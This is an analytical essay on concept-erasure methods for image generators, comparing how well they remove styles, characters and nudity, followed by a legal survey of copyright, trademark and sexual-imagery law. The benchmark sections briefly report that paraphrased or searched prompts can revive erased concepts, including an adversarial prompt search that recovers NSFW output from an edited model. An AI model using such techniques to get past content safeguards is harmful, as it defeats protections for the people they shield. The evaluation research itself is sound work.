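Some methods, such as MACE, use masks to limit an edit to the regions where the target concept appears. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse in a kitchen, the mask can cover the mouse and leave the kitchen unchanged. But an illustrator's style shows in the line work and palette of the whole picture, so a mask for a style would have to cover all of it.

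*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) shows this difference inside SDXL. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the generator's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. A single dictionary of 10,240 entries, called features, covers four parts of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. The autoencoder uses at most 20 features for each image location at each step.

To find the features for a concept, Lei and Yao compared prompts that included it with matching prompts that did not, and kept the ten features that differed most in each part of the network. During generation, the software subtracts these features. Leaving out some weighting terms, the edit is

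$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \sum_{j} z_j D_j$$

where $h$ is the internal activity at one location, $z_j$ is how active feature $j$ is there, $D_j$ is the direction that the feature stands for, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Where a feature is inactive, $z_j$ is zero and the edit changes nothing. The features therefore supply their own mask.

This worked very well for nudity. The active features clustered on exposed parts of the body. Of 139 images in which a detector had found exposed body parts, it flagged only one after the edit, for an exposed foot. On a standard set of 142 prompts, the number of flagged images fell from 59 to one, while UCE left 37.

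Lei and Yao found styles harder to erase. They tried cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), Van Gogh and watercolour, and each one was spread over colour, lighting, texture, outlines and composition. Raising the number of features from ten to 50 in each part of the network weakened the styles without fully removing them. One cause was that the method ignores features that are active for more than 90% of ordinary prompts, because removing those could damage everything. Some of the features behind cyberpunk's neon glow and reflections look just as general. Most of each style did disappear when the team generated pictures from the same prompts they had used to find the features. They conclude that styles can be erased and that the hard part is finding the right features. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, which is weaker than the counts for nudity.

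Erasing an object can also change other things. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the truck vanished and the green leaked into the background. Erasing a horse could produce a person in roughly the horse's shape, because the layout was already set. A single feature responded to the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it for one animal can affect the others. A mask around a character can protect the rest of that picture, but it can't guarantee that the edit won't affect similar characters in other pictures.

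### What the model should draw instead

Many erasure methods need a replacement concept, and the obvious choice depends on the kind of concept being erased. For a style or a character, researchers usually pick a broader category, so the user still gets roughly the right sort of picture. Basu and colleagues replaced Van Gogh with "a painting", Kim and Qi's example was "artist", and Zarei and colleagues used "a character" for Batman.

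Replacing a concept with a broader category works less well for nudity, because a picture of a "person" can still show a naked one. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps "naked" to its opposite, "clothed". *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a replacement, but the overlap between "nudity" and "person" is still a problem. Both activate features for the human body, so switching off everything connected with nudity could spoil ordinary pictures of people. The method switches off only the features that the target activates and a list of ordinary concepts does not.

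The choice of replacement also affects how much an editor has to change the model. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified relative of UCE, in which the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta = W_o\,(Y - X)\,X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + I)^{-1}$$

Here $W_o$ is the original matrix, $X$ holds the features of the target concepts, $Y$ holds those of their replacements and $I$ is the identity matrix. The edit grows with the gap $Y - X$, so a more distant replacement is more likely to harm other pictures.

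In the toy example from the previous section, "Van Gogh" gave an output of 5 and the editor wanted 2, the output for "art". This formula balances reaching that target against changing the matrix as little as possible, and it settles at 3.5, halfway between the two outputs. With a closer replacement whose output is 4, it would settle at 4.5, and the matrix would change by 0.5 instead of 1.5. Either way, some of Van Gogh remains, which is the incomplete erasure that Chen and colleagues criticize. Their method, ErasePro, requires an exact match and spreads the changes over many layers, starting in the text encoder, so that the later, more sensitive layers need smaller changes.

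Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested which replacements for an erased concept do the least damage. They took 25 everyday things in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and erased one from each group, replacing it in turn with a synonym, two close relatives, the broader category, two unrelated things and an empty prompt. They checked how well the model could still draw the others, using 500 images of each.

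Replacing the target with a synonym did the least harm, but the target tended to remain. Unrelated replacements did about as much harm as an empty prompt. A close relative worked best, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, or a moving van for a garbage truck.

This result poses a problem for erasing styles and characters that does not arise with dog breeds, because the closest replacement may belong to someone else. The closest relative of an illustrator's style is probably another illustrator's style, and the closest relative of a cartoon mouse may be another studio's mouse. An engineer might therefore have to use a generic replacement and accept the extra damage it causes. Nudity does not usually present this problem, because the nearest harmless relative is usually the same person with clothes on, which no one owns.

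### Seven methods on four kinds of concept

The experiments so far suggest why one method might work unevenly. The broadest direct test is *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which compares seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It covers ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten characters or other pieces of intellectual property, and three NSFW concepts. Unlike the three-task test, it leaves out ordinary objects.

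For each concept, a language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts. The table shows the share of the resulting images in which a classifier found the target.

| Method | Characters | Styles | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 36.3% | 60.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 33.0% | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.9% | 21.3% | 33.9% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 19.6% | 34.4% |
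| Selective Amnesia | 16.3% | 19.9% | 32.7% |
| ESD | 4.7% | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| Receler | 2.6% | 3.8% | 27.2% |

UCE's results are almost enough on their own to justify separate engineering. The same calculation nearly eliminated the characters, removed less than half of the style images and barely affected the NSFW ones. Success in removing Mickey Mouse is therefore no reason to rely on it for sexual images.

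The gap between styles and characters, however, depends heavily on the method. Receler, which also uses a mask, did nearly as well on styles as on characters, so a mask evidently does not stop a method from removing a style. Safe Latent Diffusion did better on styles than on characters. For NSFW content, even the best method left the target in more than a quarter of images. All seven methods did well on celebrities, leaving them in at most 8.5% of images, down from 62.8%.

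Erasing NSFW concepts could also make a model worse at generating ordinary pictures. After MACE removed them, an automatic score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts fell from 0.17 to −1.40. Selective Amnesia raised FID from 13.2 to 53.4 when it erased NSFW concepts, but to about 26 when it erased characters.

Moon and colleagues suspect that NSFW concepts are hard to erase because so many words can lead to them. To write prompts for violent content, for example, they had a language model list themes such as war, murder and bloodshed and then combine them into scenes. Many of the resulting prompts probably imply violence without naming it, whereas a prompt for Mickey Mouse can simply name him. This may explain some of the gap between 3.4% and 60.3% for UCE. The difference between the kinds is real, but it lies in the language people use as much as in the model.

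Results were similar for an attack that searches for prompts close to the target. It produced NSFW images from the UCE-edited model 78.0% of the time, nearly as often as from the original model (79.6%). Its success rate for characters fell from 39.3% on the original model to 2.0% on the edited one.

The classifiers add some uncertainty. For characters and styles, HUB shows a vision-language model three reference images and asks whether a new image contains the target. This method was right about 83% of the time for both kinds on separate collections of labelled images. For NSFW, HUB uses Q16, a classifier trained to recognise inappropriate images in general. If an edit removed the blood from a battle scene, Q16 might still flag the battle. On the older I2P prompts, HUB found that UCE did not reduce NSFW content (33.9% before, 35.6% after), whereas nudity fell by about half in UCE's own test.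 The two tests measured different things, and three concepts are too few to show whether nudity behaves like the rest of the NSFW category.

SharedSAE removed nudity easily but struggled with styles, the opposite of HUB's results. This is probably because it acts on features of the developing image, so the wording of the prompt matters less. The hardest kind to erase may depend on where the method intervenes.

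Which method works for each kind also seems to depend on the model. On Infinity, a newer design than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, *SACE* left Van Gogh's style in 8% of images and nudity in 17.5%, but churches in 65%. ESD's two versions each did better at the other's task. ESD-x, the style version, cut nudity from 97.7% of images to 7.2% but left Van Gogh's style in 48%. ESD-u, the nudity version, left nudity in 81.7% but cut Van Gogh's style to 20%. Each version badly damaged other images in the task where it did best, so neither is a good solution. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a fixed method for each kind.

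### When the prompt does not use the name

HUB's results raise the question of how styles and characters compare when the prompt doesn't name them. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested eleven methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 18 concepts, including four artists and four pieces of copyrighted content (Pikachu, Iron Man, Homer Simpson and the Starbucks logo). When the prompt named the target, the methods handled both kinds well, scoring between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1.

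For the harder test, GPT-4o wrote implicit prompts, such as one about a lone oak under a swirling, starry night for Van Gogh. Fuchi and Takagi kept the prompts that made the original model produce the target. They ran each one through the original and edited models and scored how similar the two pictures were. Higher scores are better, since ideally only the target should have changed, but the score was zero if both a detector and a captioning model still recognised the target in the edited model's picture.

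| Method | Styles | Copyrighted content |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| MACE | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| UCE | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Receler | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| SDD | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All eleven methods scored higher on copyrighted content than on styles, with averages of 0.58 and 0.29. SDD scored almost the same on both (0.582 and 0.578), but it damaged unrelated pictures so much that its overall score was zero. On this evidence, an illustrator's style is more likely than a studio's character to reappear when the prompt is paraphrased.

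Fuchi and Takagi think that characters are harder to describe without naming them. They gave GPT-4o up to five attempts at each concept but still had to write the prompts for Pikachu and Homer Simpson by hand. The titles of Van Gogh's famous paintings, in contrast, identify him almost as well as his name does. After one method had erased "Van Gogh style", the prompt "A painting of starry night" brought the style back. The style of an illustrator with no famous titles may be harder to bring back this way.

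The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Removing a character can leave most of the picture unchanged, but properly removing a style changes the whole picture, which makes it less similar to the original and lowers the score. Some styles may therefore have scored badly even though the erasure worked. Fuchi and Takagi did not test NSFW concepts, so their results cannot confirm HUB's most striking finding.

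Their results also varied widely within a single kind, everyday objects. Most methods easily removed golf balls and gas pumps when the prompt named them, but many failed to remove one or more of cats, dogs and frogs.

### One algorithm that adapts to each concept

A defender of the one-method view can accept nearly all of this. Even if concepts depend on different layers and steps, the same algorithm can look for the right ones each time, changing only its settings.

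Much of the evidence for separate engineering comes from algorithms of this type. SDErasure selects the critical steps automatically. Zarei and colleagues use a single procedure to find the important blocks for all six categories. Tian and colleagues apply one dictionary to celebrities, styles and explicit content, and Lei and Yao do so for objects, styles and nudity.

Even the choice of replacement can be automatic. For a target $c_e$, Bui and colleagues search for the replacement $c_t$ by solving

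$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_t} \Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\epsilon_{\theta}$ is the original model's noise estimate, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the edited model's, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The inner search looks for a replacement that makes both terms large. The first is small for a synonym, because the model already treats the two words alike, so the search avoids synonyms. The second is large for a concept that the edit is disturbing, which usually means a close relative. The outer step then trains the model to make both terms small, so that the target comes out as the replacement and the replacement itself stays intact. The team uses this procedure for objects, NSFW content and artistic styles. It can also blend several concepts into one replacement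 when no single word fits.

This reply is convincing about the software. The locations, steps and replacements vary by concept and by model, and the labels "style", "character" and "NSFW" predict them poorly. An algorithm that examines each concept should do better than a fixed method for each label.

Some decisions still differ by kind. Lei and Yao set the erasure strength by hand, at 10 for most concepts and 5 for nudity. A search for a closely related concept cannot detect whether that concept belongs to another studio. A provider also needs to test each kind separately, because in HUB's figures UCE's success with characters did not predict how it handled NSFW images.

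Someone also has to define the concept for the algorithm, which Lei and Yao do with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. For a horse, the pair is easy to write. For an illustrator who paints foggy harbours in muted blues, the second prompt could drop only the illustrator's name, or the fog and the blues as well. The algorithm will accept either version, but dropping all three removes much more of what other harbour painters use.

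## The view that they are different wrongs: copyright, style and trademarks

A provider that could erase every concept perfectly would still face several different complaints. A studio objects that a picture copies its character. An illustrator objects that a picture imitates how they paint and competes with them for work. The owner of a logo usually has a complaint only if a picture misleads customers or damages the brand. People who consider these separate wrongs accept that one edit might stop all of the pictures, but they argue that the provider would still have to determine which pictures are wrongful and how much it has to remove to put things right.

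The labels engineers use can also hide what a complaint is about. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that tracks AI lawsuits, lists a case in which adult-film companies accuse Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of their films. A nudity filter would not address their complaint, which is about copying. Sexual images of real people, by contrast, raise questions of consent, which copyright and trademark law barely address.

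### What copyright protects

Copyright covers the particular way someone has expressed an idea. US law expressly excludes the idea itself, along with methods and procedures. If an illustrator paints foggy harbours in muted blues, copyright covers each painting, with its own arrangement of boats, figures and light, but anyone else may paint the same subject in the same colours.

A copyright owner who sues must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, meaning it takes too much of the protected expression. Federal courts in California, where the main American cases about image generators are pending, compare the works in two stages. They first set aside whatever copyright does not cover, such as fog or a stock pose, and compare the rest, often with the help of experts. A jury then decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the works similar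 overall, a judgement that no classifier can simply calculate.

Style can count in this comparison. In 1987 a New York court considered a film poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, in which Manhattan fills the foreground and the rest of the world appears small behind it. The judge treated style as one part of expression and ruled for Steinberg. But the poster had also copied particular buildings, the layout and the lettering, so the case is of little help to an artist when only their style has been copied.

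A substantially similar picture may still be lawful under fair use, an American exception for some unlicensed copying. In *Midjourney strikes back*, Grant (2026) lists the factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. A court cannot judge three of these from the generated picture alone.

### Why a character gets more protection than a style

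Courts treat a sufficiently distinctive character as protected expression in its own right, so a new picture of Darth Vader can infringe copyright even if it doesn't reproduce a frame from any film.

The federal appeals court that covers California set out its test for when copyright protects a character in a 2015 case about the Batmobile. The character must have physical and conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile met this test, but a generic wizard with a beard and a pointed hat would not be distinctive enough.

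This test is fairly close to what engineers mean by a concept, because both depend on something that stays recognisable from one picture to the next. Copyright law applies to what the picture shows, so a studio's complaint doesn't depend on whether the user typed the character's name.

Erasing a character can still remove more than copyright protects. The US copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 film that introduced Mickey Mouse to the public, expired at the start of 2024, so anyone in the United States may now draw that early version. Disney's copyrights in later versions continue. Erasing "Mickey Mouse" from an image generator, as Chatthee and colleagues did in their tests, will probably remove both the early version and the later ones.

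### The artists' case for protecting style

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, became an early example of the artists' complaint. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts collected by one website, compared with roughly 2,000 for Picasso. Rutkowski worried that people looking for his work online would find imitations instead.

The best version of the argument is based on the unlicensed copying, not on ownership of a style. A company took an illustrator's paintings without permission, trained a model on them, and now sells a service that produces similar pictures for almost nothing when a user enters the illustrator's name. Clients who might have commissioned the illustrator can use the service instead. Human imitators have always existed, but each had to learn the style and could paint only so many pictures. On this argument,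 the imitations are evidence of the damage that the copying did.

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, accepts much of this. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on AI, which deals with training. The Office concluded that a flood of generated works could dilute the market for human works of the same kind, and that this counts against fair use even if no generated picture is substantially similar to any particular original. It included imitation of a creator's style in this theory, which it acknowledged was new. Courts do not have to follow the report.

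Music companies have made a similar argument. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) quotes a brief by two industry associations, which complain that AI companies copy music so that their output will sound convincingly similar in style and genre. The streaming service Deezer received over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025 and nearly 90,000 by July 2026. These upload counts do not measure how much income human musicians lose, which depends on what listeners play.

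American judges disagree about dilution. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training the language model Claude on books was transformative and a fair use, although he sent the claims over Anthropic's collection of pirated books to trial. He compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. That same month, in the same federal district, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that dilution could often defeat fair use. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had offered no real evidence of dilution.

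A more recent ruling helps copyright owners, but perhaps not illustrators. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a rival search tool on material derived from them. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' reading in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

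Ross was also building a direct competitor to the service it copied from, which is a much simpler kind of market harm. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the classic injury arises when a new use makes the original's protected expression available to the public. A picture that borrows only an illustrator's style doesn't do that, so the illustrator needs the broader dilution theory and evidence of lost commissions.

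Artists have a different argument when a company uses their names. The Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, forbids false suggestions that someone has endorsed a product. Artists suing Midjourney complain that the company publicised a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles its generator could imitate. This claim doesn't require anyone to own a style, but the artists would have to persuade a court that customers could take the list as an endorsement, which seems doubtful for a list that long.

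### The reply that art depends on shared styles

Artists learn by imitation, and movements such as Impressionism exist because painters borrowed from one another. If the first person to paint in a style could own it, later artists would need permission to use it, and courts would have to decide who was first. The illustrator of foggy harbours probably learned from earlier painters of the same subject and could be sued under such a rule.

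A right in style might also favour the wrong people. Studios have large catalogues and legal departments, so they would be well placed to claim a house style and enforce that claim against independent animators.

The Copyright Office considered such a right in the first part of its report, published in July 2024, which deals with digital imitations of people's voices and appearances. The Office took seriously the concerns of the many artists who had asked for protection, but advised against covering style in a new federal law on those imitations. It said existing law might already help in some cases, such as when a company trains a model on an artist's own works to imitate their style.

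European law may protect style slightly more. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) argue in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* that EU copyright can protect stylistic choices as part of an author's original expression, alongside elements such as plot and character. They write about literature and recognise exceptions for parody and pastiche, so it would be a stretch to conclude that EU copyright gives a painter exclusive rights over a palette.

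Their experiment gives some support to opponents of a right in style. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.2 on translated historical Dutch literature and had another language model grade how closely their writing resembled the books. The models' style was already noticeably similar before this training. Some of the books may have been in their earlier training data, but it is also plausible that many writers share much of what a grader recognises as one author's style. A later attempt to make the models unlearn the books reduced the similarity substantially but left detectable traces.

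I find no good answer to the shared-styles reply as an objection to owning a style outright.

 

This argument is much weaker against the complaint about names, because a rule against selling pictures under a living artist's name would still let anyone paint in that artist's style.

The difference affects what counts as a successful erasure. Fuchi and Takagi treated it as a failure when the prompt "A painting of starry night" brought back Van Gogh's style after an edit. An illustrator who objects only to the use of their name might be content with such an edit, but one who is losing commissions would not be, because clients could still get the same pictures by describing them.

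### Why the use of a logo matters more than its appearance

A trademark shows buyers who made a product. The central wrong is using a mark commercially in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. Owners of famous marks can also sue over dilution, when someone's use makes the mark less distinctive or harms its reputation, even if nobody is confused.

Showing a logo is often lawful. The University of Alabama sued Daniel Moore, an artist who painted its football games and depicted the team's uniforms accurately. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that his paintings and prints did not infringe the university's trademarks. A generated street scene with a Starbucks sign has a similar defence, because the sign makes the scene realistic.

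Parody also gets some protection, though less when the joke is used as a brand. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled on "Bad Spaniels", a dog toy that looked like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The Court refused the toy's maker special protection for expressive works because the maker was using the joke as its own trademark. A lower court later found that the toy was unlikely to confuse buyers but damaged the whiskey's reputation.

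An engineer who erases the Starbucks logo, one of the targets in Fuchi and Takagi's tests, removes it from street scenes and parodies as well as fake advertisements, because the edit cannot depend on what the user will do with the picture. Enforcing trademark law precisely would require looking at the finished advertisement or product.

Watermarks are an important exception. Photo agencies print their names across preview images, and a generator trained on those images can reproduce the names on new pictures. Users lose almost nothing when such a watermark is removed, but their prompts don't mention it, so an edit that responds only to a brand's name is likely to miss it.

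### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs an image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The federal court in Los Angeles has combined the cases. The characters at issue include Superman, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader. According to Grant, the studios object both to the training and to a service that lets users create pictures of these characters.

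Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also wants the studios to disclose how they use AI, because evidence that they train models on other people's work would suggest that the industry considers such training fair. In June 2026 the court refused to order the full disclosure Midjourney had asked for, and Midjourney requested a review.

The studios may soon have better evidence about the training. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an entry on a site that follows AI copyright cases, describes an order of 29 September 2026 that requires Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the images, videos and captions it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The captions could show, for example, how often the company trained on pictures labelled "Darth Vader".

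Another dispute is about who does the copying. The studios accuse Midjourney of infringing directly or, alternatively, of contributing to infringement by its users. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited contributory liability in a case about an internet provider, and Midjourney moved in July to have the contributory claim rejected on that basis. The studios respond that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October, and the direct claim will remain even if Midjourney wins it.

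### The artists' case against four companies

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the main test of the illustrators' complaint. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the suit in January 2023, and other artists, including Rutkowski, joined later. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes how the artists' original complaint treated works generated "in the style" of the artists as infringements. It also relied on the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name or likeness. But the artists conceded in the complaint that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. That made it difficult to show substantial similarity, and in October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let them revise their complaint.

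The revised complaint focuses more on copying during training and on the models themselves. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the copyright claims to proceed, including the theory that a model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in some form. He left the question of whether it does contain them for a later stage.

The Lanham Act claims against Midjourney also survived. BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists them as false endorsement and trade dress. Trade dress is the overall look that identifies a product's source, such as the shape of a bottle, and the artists apply it to the recurring visual elements of their work. If the trade dress claim succeeded, it would come closer than anything else in the case to protecting a style by law.

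The case is a long way from a decision and no longer has a trial date, which had been set for September 2026. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists a hearing on 29 September 2027 on whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether the judge can decide any claims without a trial. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

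### Getty, GEMA and whether a model contains copies

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States. In the British case, it dropped its claim about training because, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains, there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

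The remaining argument was about the model itself. British law restricts importing and dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the High Court accepted that an article could be intangible. But the court ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

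Getty won a small part of its trademark claim. According to the law firm CMS, the infringements were isolated and historic, consisting of iStock watermarks on some pictures and a Getty Images watermark from version 2.1. The court rejected the claims of damage to the brands' reputation.

Both sides wanted to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court, December 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to challenge the watermark findings. Stability had argued that people who see a watermark and discard the picture are not responding to it as consumers would to a brand. She found no evidence for this and said that a watermark could serve both purposes at once.

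Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear Getty's arguments. The High Court's ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. Getty's American case is separate, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) gives the trial date as January 2028.

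In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion about a text model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court ruled that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies, even if the model holds them only as probabilities. Scharrenberg and Sun explain that the court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output because the company controls the model's design and training data. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, said in July 2026 that the case was still on appeal.

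The rulings are less contradictory than they look. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. The developer of an image model that had memorised a particular picture might lose in Munich.

If the only wrong is an infringing picture, suppressing the output can prevent it, but a filter does not remove an unlawful copy if the weights contain one. Editing the weights may not remove it either. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased celebrities often returned after ordinary further training, which suggests that the model had retained much of the information about them. Retraining without the work would be a safer remedy. The Munich ruling is about specific works, so it does not give the illustrator a claim to a style.

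### One request under three tests

Suppose a user asks an image generator for Darth Vader holding a Starbucks cup in a foggy harbour, and names the illustrator whose style it should imitate. The generator produces a convincing picture that copies none of the illustrator's paintings. The table shows roughly how US law would treat three uses of the picture.

| Use | Darth Vader | Style and name | Starbucks logo |
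|---|---|---|---|
| A print on the user's wall | Copies a protected character; fair use is arguable | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
| A magazine satire about coffee chains | Fair use is uncertain | Probably no claim | Probably lawful |
| A café's advertisement that credits the illustrator | Probably infringes | Probably a false endorsement | Probably infringes |

The satire shows that the answers can differ within one picture. The joke is about Starbucks, so the magazine has a good reason to show the logo. It has less reason to use Darth Vader. American courts are more willing to allow a parody that comments on the work it copies than a satire that uses the work to mock something else.

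The provider may be liable for producing the picture of Darth Vader, whatever the user does with it. It has no comparable reason to worry about the picture of the harbour. The logo becomes a problem mainly when it appears in the advertisement, which the provider will probably never see.

A provider that followed these distinctions would aim to stop recognisable pictures of Darth Vader, however users describe him. It might disable the illustrator's name but still let users generate pictures of foggy harbours. For the logo, it could rely on rules against deceptive use and act on complaints. It could use the same algorithm for Darth Vader and the illustrator's name, but with different targets and tests of success.

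### Whether anyone has ordered concept erasure

No court or regulator appears to have ordered a company to erase a style, character or logo from an image generator's weights. In the British Getty case, Stability gave the court a voluntary undertaking and had already retired the models concerned.

The closest court orders concern particular works. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which runs a music generator, in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil*, the ruling, which is not yet final, bars Suno from copying certain protected works, or training its model on them, without permission. It restricts Suno's use of those songs but does not forbid music in the style of Boney M.

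In the United States, Anthropic agreed with music publishers to keep its safeguards against reproducing song lyrics, a form of output suppression, and to apply them to new models. A judge approved the agreement in January 2025. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court believes Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot infringes copyright. Such liability would give developers a reason to prevent chatbots from reproducing news articles as well.

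Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models, not just erase a concept. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their data.

Companies may still have a legal reason to erase characters without a court order. The Copyright Office's report on training suggests that effective limits on a model's ability to reproduce protected material can help a fair use defence. The studios have asked the court to stop Midjourney from offering its service without measures to prevent infringement. They point out that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, and argue that it could block their characters too.

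## Why sexual images raise different legal questions

Much of what a nudity block like Midjourney's stops is legal. In most Western countries adults may pose naked, paint nudes and sell pornography, while a sexual picture of a child is a serious crime. Researchers label both the legal and the illegal images NSFW. A provider that erases "nudity" therefore treats at least four kinds of picture the same way, although the law distinguishes between them.

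### Four kinds of sexual picture

| Kind | What makes it wrongful | What the picture alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful adult nudity and pornography | Nothing in itself | That someone is naked, but not that the picture is lawful |
| Obscenity | It offends community standards and lacks serious value | How explicit it is, but not what a local jury would accept |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | The person shown did not agree | Sometimes who the person is, but not whether they agreed |
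| Child sexual abuse material | It sexualises a child | Often that the person looks like a child, but rarely whether the child is real |

Obscenity is the narrowest of these in practice. Under a 1973 Supreme Court test, an American jury asks whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that a work appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It also asks whether the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A year later the Court overturned a Georgia conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge* and held that nudity alone does not make a work obscene. A detector such as NudeNet counts exposed body parts, which is not enough to answer any of the jury's questions.

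Consent is even harder to detect. An adult performer might generate a realistic nude of herself to sell to subscribers, and a stalker might generate an identical picture to humiliate her. Only the stalker has wronged her, but no erasure method could use a text embedding to block only the stalker.

A child's age is more visible, though some adults look young and an invented person has no actual age. British law judges a realistic fake by whether it gives the impression of showing a child. American law has had much more trouble with invented children.

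### When no real child was involved

In 1982 the US Supreme Court let states ban sexual pictures of children even when the pictures were not obscene, largely because making them meant abusing a child. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors, because such an image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

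Congress tried again in 2003, extending the definition of child pornography to computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from those of a real minor. The 2002 ruling leaves the constitutionality of that rule in doubt where no real child is involved. Congress also banned obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. Convictions are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge when a picture puts a real child's face on an adult's body. Several appeals courts have upheld such convictions because the child is identifiable and is harmed.

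The ban on obscene depictions has a gap, because the Supreme Court has protected private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that protection to dismiss the possession charge against a man accused of making abuse images with Stable Diffusion. The judge let the other charges continue, including one of sending obscene material to a minor. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

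The argument that synthetic pictures have no victims is also weaker for AI than it was for the computer graphics of 2002. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a huge list of links to captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. If a generator learned from photographs of real abuse, part of the wrong happened during training, and suppressing the output does not undo it. The illustrators make a similar argument about their paintings, though far less is at stake.

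The UK does not draw the American distinction. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that making, possessing and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material were illegal in the UK before Parliament addressed the tools used to create it. Keeping the same file on a home computer could therefore be a crime in London but constitutionally protected in Wisconsin.

### The Take It Down Act

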